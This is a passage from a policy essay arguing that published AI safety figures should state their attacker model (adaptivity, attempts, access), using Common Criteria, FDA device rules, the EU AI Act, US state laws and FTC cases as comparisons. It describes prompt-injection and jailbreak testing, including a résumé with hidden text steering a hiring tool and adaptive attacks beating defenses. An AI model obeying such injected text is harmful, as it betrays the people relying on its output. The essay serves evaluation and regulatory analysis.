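The statement was still useful because it gave critics something to quote. Miller's email, sent two days after the press release, already linked to Shapiro's analysis. By March 2003 the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner was asking what the heavily promoted certificate meant, in *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Shapiro's essay kept circulating for years. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that someone linked to it whenever Common Criteria was in the news, and that people often overstated what an EAL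 shows about security.

People continued to quote the level alone after the criticism. The full title of a later Microsoft blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, describes the result as "a measure of how secure" those products are.

The profile's wording was also less clear than Shapiro's quotation suggests. In a mailing-list exchange, Jim Hughes noted that the profile also describes an environment with "a moderate level of risk to the assets". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that "moderate" was an unfortunate word. He blamed a kind of "grade inflation" in the Common Criteria community, which feared that people would see high assurance as impossibly difficult. An AI developer that described its attacker as "moderately skilled" would invite the same dispute. A specific description, such as "15 attempts, no knowledge of the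 filters", is harder to misread.

### What an EU certificate must show

Under EUCC, vendors may put a label on a certified product that states part of the attacker model. If they do, the label must show the AVA_VAN level, the overall assurance level ("substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2, "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5), and a QR code that links to the certification details. Vendors can't assess their own products, and may promote a product as certified only within the scope on the certificate.

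The names of the levels still sound stronger than the levels are. In July 2026, H3C, a maker of network equipment, put its "Substantial-Level Certification" in the headline of a press release (H3C, 2026). H3C named the level correctly, but a reader who doesn't know the scheme can't tell that "substantial" is the lower of the two levels and requires resistance only to Basic attacks.

A "high" rating can also mislead. An expert might break a product in just under a month, with access throughout, public information and standard equipment. That attack scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14 points, so it needs Moderate potential. A product certified at AVA_VAN.3 could be open to it and still be rated "high". The label does include the exact AVA_VAN level, so a reader who knows the scale could recognize this limit.

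Neither the label nor the certificate has to list the threats and assumptions, which are in the security target. Vendors may remove proprietary details from the security target before publication, but not the threats or assumptions that readers need to understand the scope. If Windows 2000 had been certified under EUCC, its certificate would have named the protection profile, but a buyer would have had to open another document to learn that the evaluation assumed non-hostile users.

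The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) changed these rules in December 2025, and the changes partly work against each other. ENISA must now publish every security target, and the certification report must describe, as clearly as possible, any threats the product doesn't counter that seem relevant to potential users. The second requirement is similar to the IETF's rule that authors must name the attacks they leave out of scope. However, the executive summary no longer has to cover the threats addressed or the assumptions about the operating environment. The assumptions now appear only later in the report, where fewer people will read them.

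The scheme took effect on February 27, 2025. France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, one of them for a Thales tachograph card, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. ENISA has since reported a certificate at the "substantial" level from a private certification body in Spain. EU countries' older national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, as atsec's *One year of EUCC* explains. The numbering of France's 2026 certificates had reached 49 by June 1, judging by the database in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*.

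EUCC's legal basis may change. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed repealing and replacing the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which it created the scheme (*Impact Assessment Report*, 2026).

### Narrow targets and shared profiles

A vendor that writes its own security target can leave out the parts of the product most likely to fail, or assume the product won't face the attackers most likely to succeed. EUCC lets the applicant define the target, and although the laboratory checks it, a narrow target can still be consistent. Bakhtina advises buyers to look early for the evaluated configuration and what the vendor has declared out of scope. She estimates that finding these could take a purchasing manager who doesn't know the scheme more than an hour, in a document that may run to about 100 pages.

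The usual reply is that shared protection profiles prevent this, because an independent group sets the threats and assumptions for everyone. According to Jarvis, profiles were optional and took a lot of time and effort to write, so they caught on less than their supporters probably expected. They are still optional for many products under EUCC.

Windows 2000 raises a more serious problem, because Microsoft took the assumption of non-hostile users from the shared profile. A profile makes products comparable, but if it specifies a weak attacker, every vendor that adopts it gets a certificate for resisting a weak attacker.

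A stricter response is exact conformance, under which a vendor must take its requirements from the profile without dropping or adding any. This prevents vendors from tailoring the target, but also from claiming more than the profile requires. It would have left the assumption about Windows users in place. Exact-conformance evaluations are still moving to the new edition. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), they can start under the old edition until December 31, 2026, two and a half years after the deadline for other evaluations.

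ISO (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation, in which evaluators search for any practical way to defeat the product, from specification-based evaluation, in which they carry out checks defined in advance. A regulator that prescribed tests for AI systems would have to choose between the same two approaches.

### Cost, time and changing products

Shapiro wrote that Microsoft spent "millions of dollars" on documentation for the Windows 2000 certificate, but he gave no source or breakdown. His figure would be a poor basis for estimating the cost of an AI rule, especially one that only required developers to describe tests they had already run. Most of the expense he described came from documenting the product for evaluators, which a disclosure rule wouldn't require.

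Schemes can control the cost of an evaluation by fixing its length beforehand. To support this, the European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) sets out evaluators' skill levels and the estimated work for each task. For AI, a fixed number of expert hours would also give readers part of the attacker's budget.

Certificates can also go out of date. Bakhtina's team matched known vulnerabilities to certified products and found that, excluding smart cards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. Some may have been outside the certified scope or required a stronger attacker than the one claimed, and outsiders have years to study a product after its evaluation ends, so the finding doesn't prove that the laboratories were careless.

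EUCC certificates normally last up to five years, but a new attack can end one early. When a vendor learns of a possible weakness, it must analyze the impact and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. If an attacker at the claimed level could exploit the weakness and the vendor can't fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate. The rating of an old attack can also fall. According to the methodology, once someone distributes an easy tool for an attack, people with little expertise can carry it out. Publishing a jailbreak likewise lets people with little expertise use it.

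Vendors may sell a product under its certificate only if it is identical to the one the laboratory tested. Windows 2000's certificate, for instance, covered three editions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. Under EUCC, a minor change needs only a maintenance report, but a change that might weaken the product's assurance requires a new evaluation. Vendors can also have their patching process certified in advance, which lets them release some critical fixes while the laboratory is still reviewing them.

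Retraining an AI model would probably count as a major change, because it can alter the model's response to any attack. Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so a full evaluation of one model might not have finished before the next came out.

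## Medical device labeling: performance stated for a defined use

A buyer may have to open a second document to learn which attackers a Common Criteria product resists. US medical device law puts the conditions of a claim closer to the claim itself. The maker must state what a device is for. Makers of diagnostic tests must also state how well the test performs and when its results become unreliable. Selling a device with misleading labeling is illegal.

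These rules deal mainly with disease and human error. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to show the regulator how they protect those devices from hackers, which is closer to what the AI proposal would require.

### Performance tied to intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use. The maker writes "indications for use", which name the disease or condition the device will diagnose or treat and the patients it is for. To sell the device later for a substantially different purpose, the maker generally needs a new authorization. A program cleared for finding strokes in adults' brain scans isn't cleared for finding tumors, even if it can find them accurately.

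Diagnostic tests on samples such as blood or saliva have more detailed rules, in section 809.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2014). The FDA breaks the section's main list into 15 items, from the product's name to the date of the label. Four of these items have close parallels in AI testing.

| Item on the label | What the maker must state | Nearest equivalent for an AI safety figure |
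|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the test is for | The kind of harm, and the product tested |
| Limitations | Situations that could spoil the result, and any need for a second test | Attacks and settings that the figure doesn't cover |
| Expected values | The usual range of results, and the population in which the maker established it | The goal set and its source |
| Performance characteristics | Accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, as appropriate | The attack success rate |

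The rule also requires the maker to compare the test with a generally accepted method, using samples from people with and without the condition, and to summarize the data. An AI developer would do something similar by naming its grader and giving the grader's error rates. The three-field proposal doesn't require this.

The information can be split across documents. In advice to laboratories that make their own tests, the FDA expected some to put a summary in the main document and the details in others, such as the test protocol. A court struck down the FDA's broader rule for those laboratories in 2025, but the labeling rules for manufacturers still apply. For the instruments that run tests, the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements* adds items such as calibration, operating limitations and hazards.

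The EU has similar rules in Regulation 2017/746. A test's instructions must state its intended purpose, intended user, performance and limitations. For tests in the two highest risk classes, the maker must also write a public summary of safety and performance. Regulation 2017/745, which covers other medical devices, forbids claims that could mislead users about a device's purpose, safety or performance.

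### Several correct figures for one HIV test

In 2012 the FDA approved the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test for people aged 17 and over. It was the first HIV test that Americans could buy without a prescription and carry out entirely at home. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a tube of liquid and reads the result after 20 minutes.

In a study of untrained users, the test gave a positive result to about 92% of people who had HIV (its sensitivity) and a negative result to 99.98% of those who didn't (its specificity). The test can miss infections from the previous three months, and anyone who gets a positive result needs a second test in a medical setting.

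Trained staff had been using a professional version of the test for years. Its sensitivity on the same kind of mouth swab was 99.3%, so it missed about one infection in 140, while the home version missed about one in 12. The studies had different participants, so user error may not explain the whole difference. But a maker that printed 99.3% on the home kit would have misled its customers, even though the figure was correct for trained staff.

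A person who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability, the positive predictive value, also depends on how common HIV is among the people taking the test. If *p* is the share who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this formula, and the matching one for negative results, to the home test.

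| Share of users with HIV | Chance that a positive result is right | Chance that a negative result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 1 in 113 |
| 1% | 97.9% | About 1 in 1,240 |
| 0.1% | 82.2% | About 1 in 12,500 |
| 0.01% | 31.5% | About 1 in 125,000 |

In the last group, a positive result from the same test is more likely to be wrong than right. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, which may not be true if one group has many recent infections.

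A clinic that knows roughly how common HIV is among its patients can do this calculation from the label. Buyers of AI systems can't adjust a safety figure so easily, because no reliable formula converts a result for one attacker into a result for another. If a buyer faces a different attacker from the one in the test, the developer usually has to run another test. Stating the test conditions is therefore more important for AI developers than for makers of HIV tests.

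### What makers of AI devices publish

Most AI-enabled medical devices analyze images, so the itemized rules for diagnostic tests don't apply to them. Two studies examined how much the makers of AI devices disclose. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) covers the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorized from 2015 to 2020. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries for 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023.

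| What the public documents contained | Devices |
|---|---|
| Number of patients or samples in the evaluation | 71 of 130 (55%) |
| Evaluation at more than one site | 37 of 130 (28%) |
| Sign that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups | 17 of 130 (13%) |
| Comprehensive results of performance studies | 46.1% of 692 |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% of 692 |
| Their race or ethnicity | 3.6% of 692 |

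A model's performance can depend heavily on where it is evaluated. Wu and colleagues trained models on X-rays from one hospital system to detect collapsed lungs, and the models did much worse on X-rays from other systems.

Both studies counted only what was public, so they don't show that the FDA approved the devices without seeing the missing information. Some of the devices may not have needed a study of patients. But information that only the FDA has seen is of little use to a doctor choosing between two devices.

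The FDA has proposed a partial remedy. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card (a short, structured description of an AI model) and shows how to fit one into the public summary. The guidance is still a draft. The FDA put it on the second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

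### Section 524B and the hostile hospital network

A diagnostic test's measured performance in one group of patients can be a fair guide to its performance in the next, because patients rarely try to defeat the test. But hackers trying to defeat a device's defenses can change their methods after the maker has finished testing.

Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device that could connect by accident, even if its maker never meant it to. An applicant for authorization must:

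- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a process for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and release patches
- give the FDA a list of the device's software components, known as a software bill of materials
- meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The section doesn't mention attacker models, which come from the FDA's guidance. The FDA issued the latest version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on February 3. It asks makers to submit a threat model, which in the FDA's usage covers the system's weaknesses and defenses as well as its attackers. Makers should explain why they chose their method and state any assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

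The FDA gives the example of assuming that hospital networks are "inherently hostile". It recommends that makers assume an attacker who controls the network and can alter, block or replay messages. This attacker is close to the default one in the IETF's guidelines, and the assumption is almost the opposite of the Windows 2000 profile's, which is that users are "non-hostile". The FDA also recommends that makers plan for the least secure network on which they expect hospitals to use the device.

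Another document in the submission covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. In one of the FDA's examples, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and there are too few staff to watch every patient. A malicious web page could similarly affect many AI agents at once.

The FDA tells device makers to assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness rather than how likely an attack is, because it considers that likelihood impossible to calculate from past incidents or models. An attack success rate has the same limit, since it describes what happens when someone attacks but not how often anyone will. The FDA also warns that a weakness a tester managed to exploit will probably become easier for real attackers to exploit as the device ages.

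Makers should submit the results of penetration tests. The FDA lists five things that each report should include.

| In the penetration test report | Nearest field in the AI proposal |
|---|---|
| Independence and technical expertise of the testers | None |
| Scope of the testing | Access level, in part |
| Duration | Turns and attempts, in part |
| Methods | Adaptivity, in part |
| Results, findings and observations | The safety figure itself |

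If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report and the device maker's assessment of the findings, including its reasons for leaving any problem unfixed. An AI developer that summarizes an outside test in one sentence of its system card gives readers much less.

The list is less demanding in other respects, since it doesn't explicitly require the number of attempts the testers made or what they knew about the defenses. Those details could make a large difference for AI, as they did in scoring the 100-hour attack on Opus 5.

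All this is guidance, and the FDA says that "should" means recommended but not required. A maker can take another approach if it satisfies the law. But section 524B also makes applicants submit whatever information the FDA may require to show that the device meets the cybersecurity requirements, and a company waiting for permission to sell has a strong incentive to follow the FDA's advice.

Congress fixed the duty in law and told the FDA to review its guidance within two years and periodically after that. The FDA can therefore change the details without waiting for a new law, which is useful in a field where attacks change quickly. The February version of the guidance replaced one from June 2025.

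### What hospitals receive

The FDA suggests 14 kinds of security information for a device's labeling. They include recommended firewalls and passwords, the network ports the device uses, the software bill of materials, settings that could increase risk if a user changed them, and the date security support ends. Most of this information helps hospitals protect the device. The list doesn't include the threat model or the results of penetration tests.

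Hospitals can get more information from a standard form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2). The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), an industry group, created it in 2004 with a health technology society and other security experts. In *How MDS² Data Can Inform Smarter Medical Device Workflows*, Geffen and Upendra compare a software bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food package and the MDS2 to the nutrition facts.

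NEMA published the current edition of its *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* in 2019. Device makers answer 240 questions about 23 security capabilities, according to the trade magazine TechNation. One question is whether the device installs software updates automatically. Most answers are yes or no, a format the designers chose to leave little room for interpretation.

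The form is voluntary. In 2020 Geffen and Upendra wanted regulators to encourage its use, and thought every sale should ideally include one. They also reported many hospitals already insisted on an up-to-date form before buying. Large customers of AI companies could similarly refuse to consider safety figures that don't state their attacker model, without waiting for a regulator.

Yes-or-no answers about a device's defenses are easy to compare but give little information about how well those defenses work. Two devices could both have a "yes" for access controls even if an expert needs an hour to get past one and a month to get past the other. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff, reported an expert's advice to supplement the form with questions about AI devices, including which threats the maker had modeled, what it had assumed about the data going into the device, and what happens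 if an update changes the model's behavior. A hospital that has to ask these questions lacks the information that an attacker model would supply.

### Full detail for the regulator, a summary for users

The FDA generally can't publish a device maker's trade secrets or confidential business information. When it authorizes a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. The full submission stays confidential, though people can obtain parts of it through a public records request after the FDA removes the protected material.

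| Information | FDA | Hospitals and other users | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Recommended | Not on the FDA's list for labeling | Usually confidential |
| Penetration test report | Recommended | Not on the FDA's list for labeling | Usually confidential |
| Software bill of materials | Required for cyber devices | Recommended | Up to the maker |
| Instructions for secure setup | Recommended, as part of the labeling | Recommended | Up to the maker |
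| Performance in patients, where the maker studied it | Detailed results | Summary in the labeling | Summary, often incomplete |

A developer could give a regulator the transcripts of successful attacks and publish only the number of attempts, the access level and the result. This would address the objection that disclosing details of the attacker model could help attackers.

The FDA's approach probably keeps too much from users. Nobody outside the FDA can check whether a maker assumed a hostile network or a friendly one, so the assumptions need to be public even if the evidence behind them isn't. Shapiro could criticize the Windows 2000 certificate only because its protection profile was public, as security targets still are under Common Criteria.

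The FDA is now considering a similar division for generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper proposes a risk framework based on how independently the software acts and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper isn't even draft guidance. It lists 26 questions, including some about "foundation model device master files".

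These files would help a device maker that builds on another company's AI model without knowing everything about it. The model's developer could voluntarily send the information to the FDA, which would keep it confidential and use it to assess the device. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to the FDA's practice with drugs, where a company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company that uses them.

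Nobody has tried the idea on a generative AI device. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The idea would also leave a device maker relying on safety tests whose conditions only the FDA knew, unless the developer published those conditions separately.

### Misbranding and off-label use

The FDA's power over claims comes from the law on misbranding. A device is misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular" or lacks adequate directions for use. Labeling includes the label attached to a product and the printed and graphic material that accompanies it, according to the legal definition the FDA quotes in a talk on the diagnostic rules. The FDA can warn the company, or ask a court to seize the devices, stop their sale or punish those responsible.

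Labeling can also mislead by omission. Under the law, whether labeling is misleading depends partly on whether it leaves out facts that are material in light of the claims made. A maker that gave home users the 99.3% sensitivity figure without mentioning trained staff could therefore break the law even though the figure is true.

Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could treat a claim as misleading because it left out a material condition. For example, a developer might advertise that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 0% of the time without saying that the result applied only with its strongest safeguards on. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that the number was wrong or that anyone had been harmed. It would still have to show that the missing condition was material, which is easier if a rule has already listed which conditions are material.

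The same principle applies to security. The FDA warns that inadequate cybersecurity information in a device's labeling may make the device misbranded. For cyber devices, a maker commits a separate violation if it fails to maintain its security processes or release the required patches.

These laws mostly restrict what companies claim and sell, and have much less effect on how doctors use a device. US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a patient or condition outside its indications, which is called off-label use. The maker generally can't promote such uses, but a doctor can run an AI program on a teenager's scan even if the maker tested it only on adults. The published accuracy might not apply, and the FDA wouldn't normally intervene.

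The label still helps that doctor, who can see that the patient differs from the people in the study and can look for other evidence or treat the result more cautiously. Similarly, a disclosure rule wouldn't stop a company from building a browser agent on Claude Opus 5 without Anthropic's filters, but the company could see from the words "auto mode on" beside the 0% that the figure didn't cover its product.

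## What AI laws and standards already require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires developers to state the attacker model alongside a published safety figure. Several have partial requirements, and one European code requires developers to name the attackers they guard against, but this covers only thieves and intruders. The most detailed disclosures mostly go to a regulator, and developers need to publish only summaries.

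### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. High-risk systems include hiring and credit-scoring tools (Annex III) and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices (Annex I).

Under Article 13, the instructions that a provider gives to a deployer (the organization that uses the system) must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on those levels. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. It lists kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err,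 but doesn't mention how long the attacker keeps trying or what the attacker knows.

Suppose a job applicant hides text in their résumé that tells a hiring tool to recommend them. The applicant is an unauthorized third party trying to alter the output, so the tool must resist the attack. (The wording fits jailbreaks less well, because the attacker is often an authorized user.) The provider tests the tool and states in its instructions for use that 2% of such attacks succeed.

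Article 13 does not mention attempts or adaptive attackers. But if the provider knows that the rate rises when applicants can try again, the number of attempts looks like a known circumstance that affects the result. So does a filter that the deployer can switch off. On this reading, Article 13 already requires providers of high-risk systems to state much of an attacker model. The reading is natural, but no court has confirmed it, and a provider could argue that "circumstances" means conditions of use and not the attacker's skill.

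A recital to the Act also urges providers to keep performance information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

The instructions go to deployers, but for most Annex III systems providers must also put them in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, 16 and 12 months later than the original dates, respectively.

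The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers. A standard could therefore define the "circumstances" in Article 13 to include the attacker's adaptivity, number of attempts and access, and the Act would not need to change.

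The main provision for general-purpose models is Article 55, which applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, so a developer could try to comply with a fixed list of old prompts. The documentation is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and developers don't have to publish it. Companies that build on a model are entitled to information about its capabilities and limitations, but the Act's list of what they must receive doesn't include test results.

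### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code or by other means. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

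That chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires each developer to set a Security Goal that specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect ...", including both insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer must explain to the AI Office how its protections meet the goal. A Common Criteria security target follows the same logic.

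However, the Security Goal covers only theft of the model, its unauthorized release and unauthorized access to it. It does not cover a criminal who pays for an account and jailbreaks the model through the chat window. A developer can therefore comply by naming the spies it expects to try to steal the weights, without naming any attacker its refusals and filters should withstand.

The Code's rules on misuse are stricter about testing than about disclosure. Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A developer that tested only with static attacks would struggle to call its testing state of the art, since adaptive attacks easily broke most of the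 12 defenses in "The Attacker Moves Second".

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. It must contain all test results relevant to systemic risks and describe how the developer ran and scored the tests. This description must cover the grader, which the three-field proposal omits.

| Proposed field | What the Model Report must contain | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
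| Adaptivity | How the developer conducted each test | Whether the attacks changed in response to the system |
| Turns and attempts | The resources that testers had | The limits on turns and attempts for each goal |
| Access level | The access that testers had, the versions on sale, the system prompt and all safety measures | Which safeguards were on for each result |

The Code also requires tests to be reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a result without knowing whether the attacker had one attempt or 200. The AI Office could therefore reasonably treat a report with these gaps as incomplete.

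The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These would show the AI Office whether the conversations had one turn or many, but would rarely show how an attack succeeded. Shade's coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time, so five random attempts would include a success less than 3% of the time. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring any other transcripts that are important for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

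Two further requirements would be useful in any rule about attacker models. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold, which could include an attacker making more than 500 attempts. They must also update the report when new developments, such as a much better jailbreak method, seriously undermine the validity of their tests.

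The public gets much less information. Samwald and colleagues require a published summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must contain "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, but the developer can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A summary could therefore report a refusal rate without describing any of the test conditions.

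The Code also mainly covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must look for other systemic risks too, but a web page that tricks one person's browser agent into forwarding their email probably isn't one. Many published prompt injection figures would therefore fall outside the Code.

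### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an equally capable model trained with less computing power isn't covered. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require developers to state the number of attempts, the attacker's access or any other test condition. They may also redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety.

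*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The paper lists how detailed developers' frameworks should be among the choices California still faces, so the state could ask for more detail.

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A developer might announce that its model refused 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons, when it had tested only old, fixed prompts and knew that an adaptive attacker usually succeeded. California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading, and a large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

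The developer has a good defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. As long as most of the industry omits some test conditions, an omission is easier to defend as reasonable. The ban also covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't cover figures for fraud, ordinary hacking or most prompt injections.

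New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". That requirement arguably covers all three fields, because nobody can repeat an attack without knowing how the attacker adapted, how many tries it had and what it could access. That version would also have banned knowingly making materially misleading statements or "omissions".

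Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The June wording is therefore more useful as a model for drafting a rule than as a guide to what New York developers must do. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Whether omitting the attacker is already deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by almost any company, regardless of the risk or how much computing power a model needed. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them.

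Three FTC cases resemble a safety figure without its attacker model. All three ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations.

- **Workado** sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing.
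- **IntelliVision** sold facial recognition software and claimed that photos or videos couldn't trick it. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this.
- **Zoom** advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the company itself from reading users' meetings. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have let it do so.

Workado is the closest parallel for a number that holds only under narrow conditions. IntelliVision's claim was about resistance to attack. Its settlement with the FTC required it to have competent testing behind any future claims about accuracy or effectiveness. It also had to document test details such as the method and the source and number of images, but it did not have to state them beside its claims.

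Zoom's case shows that a claim can imply an attacker model without giving any numbers. "End-to-end" encryption means that even the provider can't read customers' messages. "Resistant to prompt injection" is vaguer, but a customer might reasonably take it to cover attackers who try more than once.

These precedents suggest how the FTC might treat different omissions. The examples are invented, apart from the test results.

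| Claim | What the developer leaves out | Already deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement to companies that use the bare model: "0% of browser attacks succeed" | The result needs filters that these customers don't get | Probably |
| An advertisement: "Blocks 99% of jailbreaks" | The test used old prompts, and the developer knows that adaptive attacks often work | Quite possibly |
| A system card: "2.0% attack success" | Nothing, but the 15 attempts appear only in a table on the next page | Probably not |
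| A system card: "2.0% within 15 attempts" | Whether the attacker knew how the defenses worked | Hard to prove |

The FTC considers how a claim would strike the people it is aimed at. A security engineer reading a 200-page system card can be expected to look for the method, but a small business that sees only the advertisement can't. Accurate details further down may not correct a misleading headline, which is a problem for launch posts that leave the conditions of a claim to the system card.

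A developer's best argument is that silence isn't generally deceptive. No company can disclose everything, and the FTC usually has to identify a statement that the omission makes misleading. The FTC may have a stronger argument that the developer lacked a reasonable basis for its safety claim than that it left out the attacker model. A test against fixed prompts supports only a claim about fixed prompts, so a developer that claims more needs further evidence.

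Deception law can already reach the worst cases, but it is a poor substitute for a rule requiring developers to state their attacker model. The FTC works through individual cases, often long after customers have relied on a claim. Its settlements bind only the company involved and don't specify which conditions other developers should state. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading omissions, but it protects consumers, not the corporate buyers who use many of the safety figures.

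### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

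The accord doesn't mention attacker models or published safety figures. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designed a filter to catch known jailbreaks, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked as intended even if an adaptive attacker could get past it in an hour.

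In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
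| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for "minimum internal standards for internal controls" but doesn't specify their contents. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six companies could all meet the January deadline with different ideas of a realistic attacker.

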